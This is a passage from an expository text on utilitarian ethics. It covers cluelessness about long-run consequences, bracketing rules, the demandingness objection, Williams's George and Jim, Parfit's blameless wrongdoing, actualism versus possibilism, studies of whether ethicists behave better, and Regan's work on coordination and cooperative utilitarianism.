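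Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a young child's life by distributing bed nets cost about $4,500 on average, while an average wish costs about $7,500. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, regard this as an easy choice. Mogensen argues that someone who aims only at the greatest good, and takes long-run effects seriously, is permitted to give to either charity. He concludes that effective altruists cannot support their usual priorities with any compelling decision theory unless they play down how uncertain the long run is. He presents this as a challenge they should face and leaves open whether they can meet it.

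Two options can both be permissible without being equally good. If two charities were exactly equal, an extra unit of benefit from one would be enough to prefer it. An extra unit in the table moves the range to between −198 and +202, and the question stays as open as before. People happily choose at random between options they know to be equally good, but Greaves observes that many donors feel uneasy about choices like Ada's. She doubts that a rule permitting both options can explain this unease, because it treats the two cases alike. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. She also notes that the same structure appears in choosing a job, having children or giving up caffeine, where most people decide without much distress. Perhaps the unease about charity is excessive, but people can be calm about a choice without knowing which option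 is better.

Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, replies that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue despite great uncertainty about the distant future. In the example, the long-run part of the expected value lies between −200 and +200, so a sure gain of more than 200 units would make the total positive. This reply works only if the long-run stakes do not grow along with the benefit. Saving three hundred children brings three hundred times the short-run gain of saving one, but it also affects population correspondingly more, so the sign of the total remains undetermined.

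Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that even if nobody can trace the effects of one act, people may have good statistical reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, and can follow strategies based on those patterns. If the record showed that donations of a certain kind had good long-run effects between 55% and 65% of the time, the expected value would lie between 101 and 301 and Ada should donate. Such a record would be the right sort of evidence, but historical records cover centuries at most, while the effects that concern Lenman continue for as long as there are people.

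Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) concerns background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how much value the world contains apart from one's own act. If this uncertainty is the same whatever Ada does, a sure gain of 1 unit raises the chance that total welfare reaches any given level, however uncertain the rest is. She can therefore see that the gain is better without calculating an expected value. Tarsney showed that, with enough background uncertainty, the same is true of many risky options with higher expected value. This is a good answer to the worry that the universe is too large and obscure for small benefits to count. In complex cases, however, the worry is that Ada's act changes the probabilities of the large effects, so the uncertainty depends on what she does.

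### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Many people would say that Ada should donate the nets because she knows they save children and knows nothing useful about their other effects. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into rules for choosing. It uses a simplified version of Mogensen's case in which the only long-run question is whether the world will use up its resources.

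| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If Ada pays for the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. If she pays for nets, it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected value of the wish is therefore 6, while that of the nets is somewhere between −60 and 15. Judged by total expected value, neither choice is better.

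Under bottom-up bracketing, Ada considers one beneficiary at a time, sets aside everyone for whom she cannot say which option is better, and adds up the rest. She sets aside future people and compares 10 with 1, so she chooses the nets. Under top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the total shows which option is better, and if the same option is better for all of these groups, she chooses it. The largest such group consists of the two children, so she chooses the nets again.

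The rules lead to different conclusions when uncertainties about different people offset each other. Suppose two relief plans help Ada, Ben and Cora to different degrees depending on the weather, and we have no evidence about how likely rain is.

| Plan | If it rains (Ada, Ben, Cora) | If it stays dry (Ada, Ben, Cora) | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

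Nobody can say which plan is better for Ben, or which is better for Cora. Under the bottom-up rule, we set both of them aside and choose plan A because Ada gains 1 unit, although plan B has a higher total whatever the weather. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down rule, under which we choose B because the total for all three is certain to be higher. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, defends the bottom-up rule as a response centred on individual people. Universal utilitarians cannot use that defence, because accepting a certain loss of 9 units of total welfare directly conflicts with their standard.

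Even the top-down rule can rank options in a circle, because it may set aside different people in each comparison. Suppose these are the plans, and again we know nothing about the weather.

| Plan | If it rains (Ada, Ben) | If it stays dry (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Plan A beats B, and B beats C, because in both comparisons only Ada's interests definitely favor one plan. But C beats A, because its total is higher whatever the weather. Someone who followed these rankings through a series of offers could end up accepting a slightly worse version of a plan she already had. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having people discard every sequence of choices that leads to a definitely worse total, then compare the remaining sequences as wholes. They acknowledge that their revised rule may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful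 information.

The rules must also specify who the beneficiaries are. If an act changes who will exist, nobody can compare how a future person fares under each option. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time in place of people, but then the verdict may depend on where one draws the boundaries.

Universal utilitarians also cannot justify bracketing as a decision method in the way they can justify Ada's rule about promises. Ada's rule is justified because following it leads to more welfare. To justify bracketing in the same way, they would have to know that people who ignore uncertain long-run effects produce more welfare in the long run, and nobody knows that. Kollin and colleagues allow readers to treat bracketing as a claim about what to choose, without implying that the chosen option is better. But a person who adopts it adds a principle of choice that the universal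 standard does not supply.

Recent work on cluelessness also deals with unawareness. People know there are possibilities they have never thought of, and they can group these into a single "catchall". But there is no principled way to decide how probable the catchall is, and Kollin and colleagues argue that this should widen the range of probabilities considerably. They apply this to events that would fix the course of the far future, such as human extinction. Even if extinction may clearly be bad, it is much less clear which acts make it less likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill had argued that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, and they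 think bracketing favours near-term work.

Unawareness can also affect near-term work. A comment on a forum post about the paper, also titled *Bracketing Cluelessness*, points out that someone may think she can judge an act's effects on a certain group, then realise that the mechanisms are too complex or unfamiliar for her to do so. She then has to set that group aside too. Bracketing therefore helps only as far as people can predict near effects reasonably well.

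### How well people predict near effects

In December 2021 the behavioural scientist Katherine Milkman and her colleagues published a test of this kind in *Nature*, which they called a megastudy, meaning one large experiment that compares many interventions on the same outcome. About 61,000 members of an American gym chain signed up for a four-week programme to help them exercise more. Thirty scientists from fifteen universities designed 53 versions, mostly combinations of messages and small rewards, and the researchers compared them with a control group. According to *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins 2022), 24 of the 53 versions had a statistically significant effect, raising weekly visits by 9% to 27%, or 0.14 to 0.40 visits above the control group's 1.48. The most effective version rewarded people for coming back after a missed workout.

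The researchers also asked behavioural practitioners, public health academics and members of the public to predict the results. All three groups expected effects about ten times too large, and they failed to predict which versions would work best. Collins thinks their failure to pick the best versions proves less than it seems to. Each version received only 17 forecasts from the public, 9 from academics and 5 from practitioners, and each forecaster saw just three versions. With around a thousand participants per version, the experiment could not reliably distinguish most versions from each other.

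*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a later megastudy in which forecasters did better. Nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers received either no message or one of 22 sets of text messages encouraging them to get a flu shot. All 22 sets raised vaccination rates, and the most effective one told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you". This time each forecaster judged every set. Collins reports that lay people's predictions correlated with the results at 0.6 and came close to the average increase. The predictions of the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results. Neither group picked the most effective set.

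So even over a few weeks, with a single outcome to predict, experts can be badly wrong about the size of an effect and about which of several similar measures is best. They were much less wrong about direction. Only one of the 53 gym programmes did worse than the control group, by a margin too small to be significant, and none of the flu messages did. Where forecasts fail, researchers can run experiments instead. Moore doubted that anyone could prove a moral rule useful unless people already generally practised it, partly because the conditions that would make a new rule useful might not exist yet. Researchers can test a new practice under existing conditions before most people adopt it.

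Experiments also have limits. Duckworth and Milkman note that megastudies have mostly followed people for no more than a month or two, and that it is much harder to assign people at random to different laws or policies. They also warn that the best result in a large experiment is probably partly luck, so its measured effect is likely too high. Gym visits are only a rough guide to welfare, since someone who exercises more may enjoy it, resent it or spend less time with friends.

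### Where the standard gives direction, and whether its rivals do better

The universal standard therefore gives useful guidance when people can measure or reasonably predict the near-term effects and have no evidence that the later effects favour either option. If two vaccines protect equally well and one causes more pain, the standard favours the less painful one, because nothing suggests that the extra pain makes the distant future better or worse. Jill's choice between the safe drug and the two risky ones is less clear, because John's survival may affect how many descendants he has. But if his age or condition means that he will have no more children, most of this complication disappears.

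When a choice predictably affects population, economic growth or political institutions, we may know its near effects well and still not know whether its total effect is good or bad. Much of what governments and large charities do is of this kind. The standard still identifies the questions whose answers would settle the matter, such as whether a larger population is better for the people who come later. Until someone answers them, we cannot use it to choose between funding bed nets and funding wishes for sick children. People who fund nets anyway need some further reason, such as a rule for setting aside effects they cannot estimate (bracketing) or a special concern for those whom they know they can help.

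Theories that rank outcomes by average welfare, or give extra weight to the worse off, have the same problem. Greaves agrees with Smart that the problem extends well beyond consequentialism, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. If a theory counts consequences at only a tenth of their value and adds them to other moral reasons, the weighted value of the donation in the first table ranges from about −20 to +20, which can still outweigh a promise worth 5. Giving consequences less weight does not remove the problem if they could be large enough.

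A theory can avoid this problem only if it does not add remote effects to its other reasons. It might hold that people are responsible only for what they can foresee, or that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. It then has to explain why an unforeseen war matters less than a foreseen headache. Deontologists can still tell the bandit to spare the woman without knowing anything about her descendants. But a deontologist who runs a health ministry may break no rule whether she chooses bed nets or schools, and she then faces the same range of probabilities as a utilitarian.

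## People who cannot live by the standard consistently

People often know which option would be better for everyone and choose a different one. Even if a health minister knew for certain that bed nets would do more good than schools, she would still need taxpayers to pay for the nets, and many of them would rather spend the money on themselves. Some critics blame the universal standard for this, because they think no correct moral theory could require so much.

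### How much the standard asks

Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while people were dying in East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost about £464 million, but the world had given about £65 million. Singer argued from the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passerby ought to wade in and save even though it means getting muddy clothes.

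Singer offered two versions of the principle behind this judgement. The moderate version is that people ought to prevent very bad things if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The strong version, which he preferred, is that they ought to prevent bad things unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable importance. Neither version depends on how far away the victim is. Singer wanted non-utilitarians to accept his argument too, but the universal standard implies the strong version and also requires people to give up a smaller benefit for someone else's larger one, even when that person is not badly off.

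Suppose Ada earns £32,000 a year, many other people live on £1,000, and doubling anyone's income adds 1 unit to their welfare. If Ada gives £1,000 to one of these people, he gains 1 unit and she loses about 0.05. She should keep giving £1,000 to a different person each time until she has given away £30,000 and has £2,000 left. Another gift would then halve her income, so she would lose as much as the recipient gained.

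Singer accepted that his strong version would reduce givers to nearly the condition of the refugees, but he added some practical limits. People who exhaust themselves become less useful, and a country that gave away 40% of its national income might shrink its economy so much that it ended up giving less than if it had given 25%. Ada could hardly keep her job on £2,000 a year. These limits reduce the amount required, but it is still far more than almost anyone gives.

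Some of Singer's critics argued that famine relief only postpones starvation, because the population will outgrow its food supply. He replied that this is a reason to pay for a different kind of help, such as population control, rather than to keep the money. His reply assumes that donors know which long-run effects to aim at, which is often doubtful. But people fall short of the standard even when it is clear what it requires.

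### Whether it asks too much

According to the demandingness objection, a theory that requires Ada to live on £2,000 must be wrong about her duties. One reply is that how much the theory demands depends on the state of the world. If the poorest people also earned £32,000, Ada would have no reason to give them anything. Singer likewise noted that his principle would not require people to work full time helping others if there were no great suffering to prevent.

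The blog essay *Care and demandingness* points out that people do not treat burdensome implications as evidence against claims outside morality. For example, nobody doubts that a roof is about to collapse just because repairing it would be expensive. The comparison is less persuasive if moral duties are what people may demand of each other, since it may be unreasonable to demand something that would still be good to do.

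In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, David Sobel (2007) argues that the demandingness objection to utilitarianism relies on an assumption it cannot support. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. The universal standard requires Joe to give it to her, and many people think this asks too much of him. But a theory that lets Joe refuse also lets Sally die, and her loss is larger than his would be. If only the size of the loss mattered, that theory would ask too much of Sally. So people who press the objection must already think that losses a theory requires matter more than losses it allows.

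Ordinary morality can also require great sacrifices. Nearly everyone agrees that Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even if she will die without it, and few people call this rule too demanding. Sobel builds on the philosophers Shelly Kagan and Liam Murphy, who noticed that people object to large sacrifices when a theory requires them to help others, but not when it forbids them to harm others.

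A critic might answer that the trouble is that the demands never stop, rather than the size of any one sacrifice. Sobel imagines a morality that gives people weekends off, and replies that people whom nobody helps have diminished lives at weekends too. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), a blog post that draws on his argument, concludes that supposedly moderate views leave the worst-off with much greater burdens than consequentialism places on the wealthy.

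Sobel does not conclude that Joe must give up his kidney. He thinks that anyone who says Joe may refuse should directly defend the distinction between harming and not helping. They could still appeal to Joe's case, since a firm judgement that he may keep his kidney is some evidence that the distinction matters. Sobel allows that the objection may point to a real problem for consequentialism. But the dispute is about Joe's duty, and people who think he may refuse can agree that giving the kidney would be better.

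### George and Jim

Williams made a different objection in his book with Smart, using the example of George, a chemist in poor health who cannot find work. George's wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

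Williams's other character, Jim, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random after a protest. The captain offers to let Jim shoot one of the villagers as a guest's privilege. If Jim does, the others will go free, but if he refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

Utilitarians would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and Williams thought they would find both answers obvious. He thought the answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, though not obviously so.

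Williams also objected to how utilitarians reach these answers. On their view, George is as responsible for research he fails to slow down as for research he does himself, so the keener the other candidate is, the more reason George has to take the job. His opposition to the weapons counts only as a source of satisfaction or distress, which is small compared with what is at stake for other people. Williams thought it absurd, and an attack on a man's integrity, to ask him to treat the convictions on which he has built his life as one satisfaction among others and to set them aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation.

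Utilitarians can accept that people become happy by caring about things other than the general happiness, such as a person, a cause or a career. If everyone pursued only the general happiness, it would have no source. Utilitarians should therefore want people to have commitments, but they must also ask each person to abandon a commitment when doing so would raise total happiness.

Sobel thinks the appeal to integrity persuades people only when the project requires someone not to help. If George had built his life around developing a nerve gas and wanted to test it on a village, giving up the test would threaten his integrity just as much, but nobody would think this entitled him to go ahead. Williams could reply that commitments carry some weight but aren't always decisive, which fits his own view of Jim's case. But he would then have to say how much weight they carry and why a murderous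 commitment carries none.

Utilitarians can also reply that the world is probably better if chemists dislike working on such weapons. If so, they have reason to encourage scruples like George's, even if acting on those scruples is sometimes a mistake. Railton uses a similar idea in describing his sophisticated consequentialist, and Parfit worked it out in more detail.

### Clare's child

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called a theory indirectly individually self-defeating if a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives her will, on the whole, achieve them less well. The aim of being as happy as possible can be self-defeating in this way. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about the quality of her books that she works until she is exhausted and depressed. If she cared less, she would find her work boring and be even less happy.

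Sidgwick had accepted that aiming at everyone's happiness might fail in a similar way. Parfit thought this could happen because people who always tried to do the most good would have to suppress many of the loves, ambitions and other strong desires that give them much of their happiness.

Parfit imagined Clare, who can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much larger one. She benefits her child because she loves him. Suppose she faces five such choices, each between 10 units for her child and 30 for a stranger, and that her love adds 300 units to her life and his.

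| How Clare lives | Welfare from her love | Welfare from the five choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves her child and benefits him | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Does not love him and benefits the strangers | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Loves her child but benefits the strangers | 300 | 150 | 450 |

The last row has the highest total, but suppose that nobody who loved a child as Clare does would live that way. Loving him and benefiting him is still 200 units better than not loving him, so by the universal standard she should not stop loving him even if she could. Yet each time she benefits him, she does 20 units less good than she could have. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing, because Clare acts wrongly but from a motive that it would have been wrong for her to lose.

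Unlike Smart's blacksmith, Clare knows the bad consequences of her choice. Her excuse is that she could not reliably choose otherwise without becoming someone who does less good. This excuse covers only the choices that her love depends on. If she could help one of the five strangers without loving her child any less, this excuse would not cover her refusal. Most parents could give a good deal without loving their children less, so Clare's example does not justify ordinary levels of spending on one's own family.

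On any one occasion, nothing prevents Clare from choosing the stranger, but she predictably won't. Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat such predictions about themselves as fixed when they decide what to do.

### Professor Procrastinate

The usual example comes from the philosopher Holly Smith, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. Procrastinate is the best person to do it, but if she agrees, she will put it off and never write the comments. Suppose the possible outcomes have these values:

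| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the comments | Gets a first-rate job offer | 10 |
| Declines | Gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer | 5 |
| Agrees and never writes them | Gets no offer | 0 |

Possibilists hold that people ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action they could follow. On this view, Procrastinate ought to agree, because she could then write the comments. Actualists hold that people ought to choose the option that would lead to the best result, given what they would actually do afterward. On this view, she ought to decline, because declining would lead to a result worth 5 and agreeing would lead to a result worth 0.

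If Procrastinate does the first thing possibilists tell her to do, she will bring about the worst of the three outcomes. A friend who knew her well would advise her to decline. Possibilists can reply that good advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and lives depend on his turning right, you should not tell him to turn right.

Actualism, on the other hand, seems to let people escape duties by having bad characters. Suppose a man could refrain from killing anybody, but will freely kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today.

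Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, defended actualism and held that Procrastinate ought to decline, but also that she ought to agree and then write the comments. She can't do both, but they argued that she can still do everything she ought, because if she did agree and write the comments, it would no longer be true that she would let the student down, and she would have no duty to decline. They allowed that perhaps nobody has ever done everything they ought, but said that no ethical theory should make doing so impossible.

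Their second verdict allows us to criticize Procrastinate, which simple actualism seems not to do. She should decline, but she is still at fault for being someone who has to decline. Likewise, the man who kills one person to avoid killing ten violates his duty to kill nobody.

Actualism also gives people a reason to manage their weaknesses. If Procrastinate thinks there is a 20% chance that she would write the comments, agreeing has an expected value of 2, so she should decline. If she could raise the chance to 90% by asking a colleague to check on her every morning, which would reduce welfare by 1 unit, agreeing and asking for help would have an expected value of 9 − 1 = 8, so she should do both. Someone who considered only Procrastinate's best possible course would see no point in the visits, because on that course she writes the comments without them.

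Possibilism can excuse people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and still give his spare income to charity tomorrow, but who will in fact give only if he spends tonight reading Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilists have to let him play, because the best course he could take includes the games, whereas actualists say he should read Singer.

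The same reasoning applies to Ada's giving. Suppose she would abandon a pledge of half her income after two months but would keep a pledge of a tenth for life. On the actualist view, she should pledge the tenth, much as Singer asks his readers for a share he expects them to give. But it is convenient for Ada to believe that she would give up on the larger pledge, so she needs evidence about how much her convictions would change what she does.

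### How far conviction changes conduct

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed professors in five American states to compare ethicists with their colleagues. They received answers from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The questions covered eight issues, including voting, charity, eating meat, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these issues, the researchers could also check the professors' behavior directly, for example in public voting records.

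Ethicists had stricter opinions on some issues. Sixty per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten meat at their last evening meal. On no issue did the ethicists behave significantly better than both other groups. Of the three groups, ethicists had the closest match between conduct and opinion on voting, and the weakest on charity.

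In an earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust considered several explanations. Moral reflection might have no effect on conduct, lead people to moral truths that they then fail to act on, or help them find excuses for what they already wanted to do. The comparison assumes that ethicists were no worse than their colleagues before they took up ethics. About two-fifths of the professors did not reply, and those who did held many different moral theories, so the study does not show how people who accept the universal standard behave.

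*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment, which gives better evidence about cause and effect. The experiment divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, could watch a short video that included footage of factory farms, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other group did the same with charitable giving. Singer and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

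The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. In a questionnaire, 43% of the group that had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the other group.

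A single class changed both opinions and purchases, but most meat purchases continued. Vegetarians who knew the researchers' hypotheses led all the discussions about meat, so the students may have responded to their teachers as much as to the arguments. The researchers had not originally planned to analyze receipts, and the receipts don't cover what students ate at home.

The same researchers ran a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, with 730 students. All read the article against eating meat, and half also watched a video. According to Faunalytics' summary, 39% pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 85% of those students later reported keeping the pledge. In some discussion groups nobody pledged, and in one 81% did, which the teaching assistants attributed partly to social pressure.

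### What inconsistent practice is evidence of

The fact that some ethicists eat meat they condemn is not evidence that eating meat is acceptable. Singer made the same point about his own principle. Most people are self-interested to some degree, so few will do everything they ought to, but he thought it would hardly be honest to take this as evidence that they have no duty to do it.

A utilitarian should use evidence like this to decide which duties to teach. Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson thought that a moral code too far beyond ordinary people's capacities would lead to a general breakdown of compliance. Singer replied that people's capacities depend partly on what others around them do and expect. Giving half of one's income seems absurd where giving 5% counts as very generous, but it might seem modest in a society where nobody thought it right to have more than enough while others had too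 little. The differences between discussion groups fit Singer's reply, although a one-day pledge about meat is much easier to keep than a lifelong one to give away half one's income. The best duties to teach may differ from one society to another.

Weakness of will does not explain George's refusal, because he turns down the job believing that he ought to. Procrastinate, by contrast, can agree that she should write the comments, and Clare can agree that the stranger would gain more. If people who have thought carefully about George's case still agree with him, they are rejecting the utilitarian conclusion that he should take the job. Utilitarians then need to argue for that conclusion, and cannot simply point out that people often fail to do what they believe is best.

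## Groups that coordinate badly or comply only in part

A group can fall short of the universal standard even if none of its members has Procrastinate's weakness of will. Suppose two people care only about total welfare, and each chooses the best act available given what the other does. They may still produce less welfare than they could have together.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, illustrates this with two people called Whiff and Poof. He credits the American philosopher Allan Gibbard with a nearly identical example from 1965. Each of them has a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The total welfare depends on who pushes:

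| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the total is 6. It would fall to 0 if only one of them pushed, so each acts rightly on outcome-based rightness. But if both pushed, the total would be 10. A reform that helps only in combination with another has the same structure.

Regan calls act utilitarianism "indeterminate" because even when everyone in a group follows it, the total well-being they produce can be higher or lower. But following it never rules out the best joint result. If a group achieves the highest possible total, every member has acted rightly, since otherwise someone could have raised the total by acting differently.

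The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of good will, who knew this about each other, would reach the highest total without consulting. Regan agrees that pushing is the obvious thing to do, but not because of act utilitarianism. If Poof fails to push for whatever reason, act utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either. Even if they agree beforehand to push and then both break the agreement, each still does the best act available given what the other does. Agreeing makes them much more likely to push, but it does not change which acts are right.

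Regan's example of Charlotte, Emily and a lawn shows that people in the same position should not always do the same thing. The lawn is worth 10 units. If one person crosses it, she does 3 units of damage and gains 4 units from the short cut. If both cross, they gain 8 units but destroy the lawn, so it is best for only one to cross. We therefore can't conclude that Whiff and Poof ought to both push merely because they are in the same position and pushing is the better thing for both to do.

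| | Charlotte goes round | Charlotte crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Emily goes round | 10 | 11 |
| Emily crosses | 11 | 8 |

If two people have to do the same thing, they should both go round, but it would be better if exactly one of them crossed. The Frenchman who heated his rooms in wartime was in a similar position, since nothing marked him out as the one who should break the rule.

Smart's solution, in his half of Smart and Williams, was for each person to leave the choice to chance. If Charlotte and Emily each cross with probability p, the expected total is

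10(1 − p)² + 11 × 2p(1 − p) + 8p² = 10 + 2p − 4p².

The expected total is highest when p is one quarter, so each of them could toss two coins and cross only if both land heads. The expected total is then 10.25, slightly better than if both always went round. They would do better still to talk and decide who crosses, as long as talking used up less than 0.75 units.

### Why a rule about acts is not enough

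An alternative to act utilitarianism is the rule "do your part in whatever plan would be best if everyone followed it". If Whiff and Poof both follow this rule, they both push and get 10. But if Poof refuses to push, Whiff still pushes and the total is 0, whereas it would be 6 if neither pushed.

Regan wanted a theory with two merits. Anyone who follows it should produce the best result possible given what others do, and if everyone follows it, they should produce the best result possible for the group. He proved that no theory can have both merits if it only selects acts for each person from a list such as "push" and "do not push". In outline, the proof runs as follows:

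1. Suppose a theory of this kind has both merits, and Poof does not push.
2. Whiff must do what is best given Poof's choice, so he can follow the theory only by not pushing.
3. Because the theory is only about acts, Whiff does not have to do anything else to follow it.
4. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, Poof follows the theory by not pushing.
5. So if neither pushes, both follow the theory and the total is 6.
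6. But if both follow the theory, the total should be 10, so no such theory exists.

A theory can escape the proof by requiring something besides an act from the list. In Regan's deliberately silly example, if the other person does not push, the theory requires you not to push either and to think of a larger number than he is thinking of. Two people cannot each think of the larger number, so they can both follow the theory only by pushing.

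Regan's serious proposal is cooperative utilitarianism, which requires people to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. Each person first finds out who else is willing and able to help produce the best consequences, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Poof is selfish and will not push, Whiff should not push either, because he has nobody to cooperate with. If Poof is willing, they should both push. They can end up with neither pushing, an outcome worth 6, only if at least one of them fails to follow the theory. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar to Regan's proposal.

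Cooperating takes more than doing the right act. If Whiff and Poof both push because each mistakenly thinks it will benefit himself, they get 10 but have not cooperated. Poof will not push if he wants to cooperate but wrongly believes Whiff is selfish. Each therefore needs true beliefs about the other's motives, about the other's beliefs about his own motives, and so on without end. Regan thinks people can cooperate if they have only the first few of these beliefs, as long as none of their further beliefs are false.

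This looks circular, because Whiff has to find out whether Poof is cooperating, which depends partly on whether Poof has correctly judged that Whiff is cooperating. Regan's solution is a procedure in which each person starts by treating everyone else as a possible partner, and drops anyone who is not reasoning in the required way. Each then works out the best plan for those who remain, checks whether any of them has made a mistake, drops those who have, and works out a new plan. They act on the plan only when there is nobody left to drop and nobody in the group is still revising. Regan proves that everyone who completes the procedure correctly ends up with the same partners and the same plan.

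No real group could check its members' reasoning so thoroughly, and Regan says he is mainly concerned with theory. He also counts only the consequences of the acts people choose, leaving out any other consequences of the procedure. If checking used up more than 4 units of welfare, Whiff and Poof would do better neither to check nor to push.

### What each does and what all do together

In his rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argues that Regan's theory is unnecessary. He would keep act utilitarianism for single acts and add that a group acts rightly only if it produces the best outcome its members could produce together. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly but together they act wrongly. These judgments are consistent, just as people can be weak individually but strong together. Parfit adds that nobody is to blame for the group's wrong act, because only individuals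 can deserve blame and neither of them does.

The addition does not help Whiff decide whether to push, so Parfit relies on evidence-based rightness for that decision. If p is the probability that Poof will push, pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push if p is more than 0.375. Even if he has no idea what Poof will do and treats both choices as equally likely, pushing is worth 5 and not pushing is worth 3. Whiff and Poof also each have good reason to predict that the other will aim for the best outcome.

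Other cases are harder. If pushing together and not pushing together were equally good, Whiff and Poof could make the same choice only by luck. In another of Parfit's cases, two rescuers who cannot communicate must choose the same option out of three to save anyone. They save nine people if both choose A, and ten if both choose B or both choose C. Parfit thinks they should choose A because it is the only option that stands out. They cannot tell B and C apart, so if each picked one of those at random, they would have only an even chance of saving anyone.

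Parfit admits that people who follow the evidence can still end up with the worse result. If a credible joker tells Whiff and Poof that neither of them will push, then neither should. They would do better in that case if they followed a rule of ignoring such reports, but Parfit thinks people would more often do worse by ignoring what they know about each other.

A group's history can mislead it just as the joker does. Regan imagines that Whiff and Poof face their choice twice, and that neither pushes the first time. Each then has some reason to expect the other not to push the second time. Similarly, people in a town may have good evidence that nobody else will report a corrupt official, and that a lone complaint would only bring trouble. Each of them may be right to keep quiet, year after year. They need a way to change what they expect of each other, such as a public meeting. If a meeting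 uses up 1 unit and leads Whiff and Poof to push, the total is 9 instead of 6, so calling the meeting is the better act. Calling it can be right in the evidence-based sense, but only for someone who notices that it is possible.

In large groups, one person's act often seems to make no difference. Suppose at least 60 of 100 people must take part in a project to produce a benefit of 110 units, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. If 80 take part, any one of them could have stayed out without reducing the benefit. Singer once suggested that people should count their share of a joint benefit in such cases. Regan objects that if 99 people were already taking part, the 100th person would count a share of 1.1 units and join, although joining would add nothing and lose the 1 unit. If the benefit were only 50 units and 59 people were taking part, a 60th person would count a share of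 0.83 units and stay out, although joining would produce all 50.

Expected value gives better answers. If someone thinks every number of other participants from 0 to 99 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 100 chance that exactly 59 others will take part, in which case joining produces the whole benefit. In the original case, joining is therefore worth 110/100 = 1.1 units, and staying out is worth 1. The person should join, although joining will probably be unnecessary or useless.

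### Whether utilitarians could trust each other's words

Talking would help Whiff and Poof only if they could believe each other. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that people known to be perfect act utilitarians could not. Suppose Ada and Ben are such people, and Ada tells Ben that a bridge is closed. She will tell the truth only if she expects that to have the best consequences, which depends on whether she expects Ben to believe her. But Ben has reason to believe her only if he expects her to tell the truth. Neither expectation has a basis without the other, so Ben learns nothing from what Ada says. Hodgson argued that promises would fail for the same reason.

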